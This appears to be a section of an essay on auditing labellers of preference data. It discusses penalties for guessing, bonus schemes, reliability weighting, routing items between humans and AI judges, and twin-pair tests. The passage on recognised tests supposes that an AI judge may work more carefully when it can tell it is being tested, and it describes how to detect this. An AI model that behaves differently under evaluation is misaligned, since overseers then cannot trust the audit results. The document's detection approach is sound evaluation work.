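Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and abstaining scores zero. A rater with probability p of being right should then answer only if p is greater than c/(1 + c), because only then is the expected score above zero. If c is 3, the threshold is 75%. On a two-way choice, c has to be more than 1 for guessing to lose points on average, because a coin toss is right half the time.

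At that penalty, A, B and C each average 0.2 points per item if they answer everything. B can raise that to 0.6 by skipping the guesses. A can't improve on it if slips feel the same as right answers, and C has no reason to skip anything, since picking the longer response is right 80% of the time. The penalty discourages guessing but not the confident use of a cue. Scoring both members of each twin pair fixes this, because C is then right only half the time and averages −1.

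Labelling platforms usually don't let employers fine workers, so *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) multiplies a bonus instead. Suppose the highest bonus is $1, the confidence threshold is 75% and there are three gold questions. Each skipped question cuts the bonus by a quarter, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. Someone who skips all three still gets 42 cents. Shah and Zhou prove that any such scheme must pay something for skipping everything, because otherwise raters who knew nothing would have a reason to guess.

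They tested the idea on nine tasks with 945 completed assignments, comparing ordinary pay per right answer with two versions of their bonus. One version let workers skip questions, and the other also asked how confident they were. Both produced far fewer errors among the questions workers attempted, at similar or lower cost. When several workers voted on an answer, the skip version usually had fewer errors too, often half as many or less. However, the workers had little time to learn the rules, and the theory assumes they know how confident they are.

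Some evidence suggests that people know roughly when they are unsure. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three raters marked each of their labels as a guess, a leaning or certain. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.545 on pairs where all three were certain and 0.270 on the others. However, raters relying on a shared cue could produce the same pattern.

People also differ in how readily they skip. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) analysed the work of ten people who sorted 2,999 consumer complaints into categories and could decline to answer. Their answer rates ranged from about 75% to 97%. When complaints were ranked by a model's uncertainty, the overall answer rate fell from 97.2% on the easiest tenth to 82.7% on the hardest. If a developer drops skipped items, the dataset will be short of hard ones, so it is better to send skipped items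 to an expert.

Abstaining has also helped automatic labellers. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) let small labelling programs withhold uncertain answers. Label quality rose by 2.4 to 4.5 percentage points on three datasets, and the models trained on the labels improved by 2.1 to 8.8 points.

The form of the bonus also matters, because raters can save effort by aiming just above a pass mark. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares a company's results with what it could achieve if it could observe effort directly. In theory, going from 100 to 400 audited labels cuts the shortfall to about a quarter of its original size when the bonus rises steadily with the score, but only to about 44% when the bonus depends on a pass mark.

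### Using the results

Each pattern needs a different remedy. Taking the majority of three labels from the same rater improves A's accuracy but not B's or C's. B needs a "cannot tell" option, or a different mix of items if B's gaps are all in one subject. C has to stop relying on length, and the developer should correct C's existing wrong labels rather than delete them.

Weighting raters by overall accuracy would give these three the same weight, so it wouldn't help here. It can help when raters differ in accuracy. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimated each rater's reliability from agreement with others, then gave less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagreed. A Llama model trained this way won 46.6% of comparisons on a set of hard prompts, against 43.7% with ordinary training. Removing the labels that raters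 were least confident about gave 45.2%.

A Qwen model trained by the same method did slightly worse on those prompts, at 77.1% instead of 78.2%. Some raters got very low reliability scores only because they had labelled few items. The method uses no trusted answers, so a group of raters like C could still earn high weights. It also trained the policies directly on the preferences, so the results don't show how weighting affects a reward model.

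The best evidence about reward models concerns routing, or sending each item to the judge most likely to get it right. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues built a router that sends some items to people and others to a language model. The mixed labels produced better reward models than labels from either source alone.

Shi and colleagues had less success. People were right and the AI model wrong on 12.7% of the items, so a router that always chose the right source would have raised accuracy from the model's 65.3% to 78.0%. The team tested confidence-based routers in 260 configurations. Even with the best router chosen for each configuration, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source.

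A judge that follows a cue can be confident and wrong, so confidence is a poor guide to which items need further review. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* proposes sending a stronger AI judge the items on which a reward model is uncertain. A reward model that had learned C's rule might give wrong answers with high confidence, and those items would never reach the stronger judge. Routing items by the audit results for their type could catch such cases if twins had already exposed the weakness.

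Developers can also retrain raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* relied mainly on extra guidance, although it removed some raters. Auditors graded raters' written reasons as low, medium or high quality, and a group could leave training only when at least 85% of its reasons were medium or high. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes that gold questions with feedback can also teach raters, but a question used for teaching is no longer much use as a test. There is little evidence about how much retraining improves reward models.

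### Cost and recognised tests

The audit takes 320 judgments per rater, which is about a third of a week's work for someone who labels 1,000 items a week, and less than 3% of three months' work. Making and checking the twins probably costs more than judging them. A developer can save money by giving everyone ten twin pairs and fully auditing only the raters who do badly or who judge the most important items. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that small sets of repeats can be informative, but they leave open how much testing is enough.

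Sharing the same twins among many raters cuts the cost but makes the test easier to recognise. The survey on task assignment warns that workers can work together to identify gold questions and answer those more carefully. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) adds that questions from a small pool get repeated, and workers flag them. An AI judge may have seen public test items in training, or may judge more carefully when it can tell it is being tested.

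Making new twins from recent work reduces the problem, especially if they reach the rater or AI judge in the same way as ordinary items. A developer can also check for recognition without collecting more trusted answers. If C picks the longer response in nearly all ordinary pairs but in only 60% of similar gold questions, C has probably recognized the test. With 1,000 ordinary pairs and 100 gold questions, a gap of more than about 10 percentage points would rarely arise by chance.

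### Whether a bigger accuracy test would do

A sceptic could say that C looks good only because the longer response was better in 80% of the gold questions. If it were better in half of them, C would score 50%, and the problem would be clear without a theory of warrant. This objection is largely right. Twins are themselves a varied accuracy test, and a developer who can add only one thing to an ordinary audit should probably add them.

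But an auditor can balance a test by length only if they already suspect length, whereas twins can also expose cues that nobody has thought of. No accuracy test of any size can separate A from B if their errors are spread evenly over the items and each item appears once. This difference hardly matters for a reward model trained on the labels they have already given, but it matters when deciding what to pay for next, because asking again improves A's labels and not B's.
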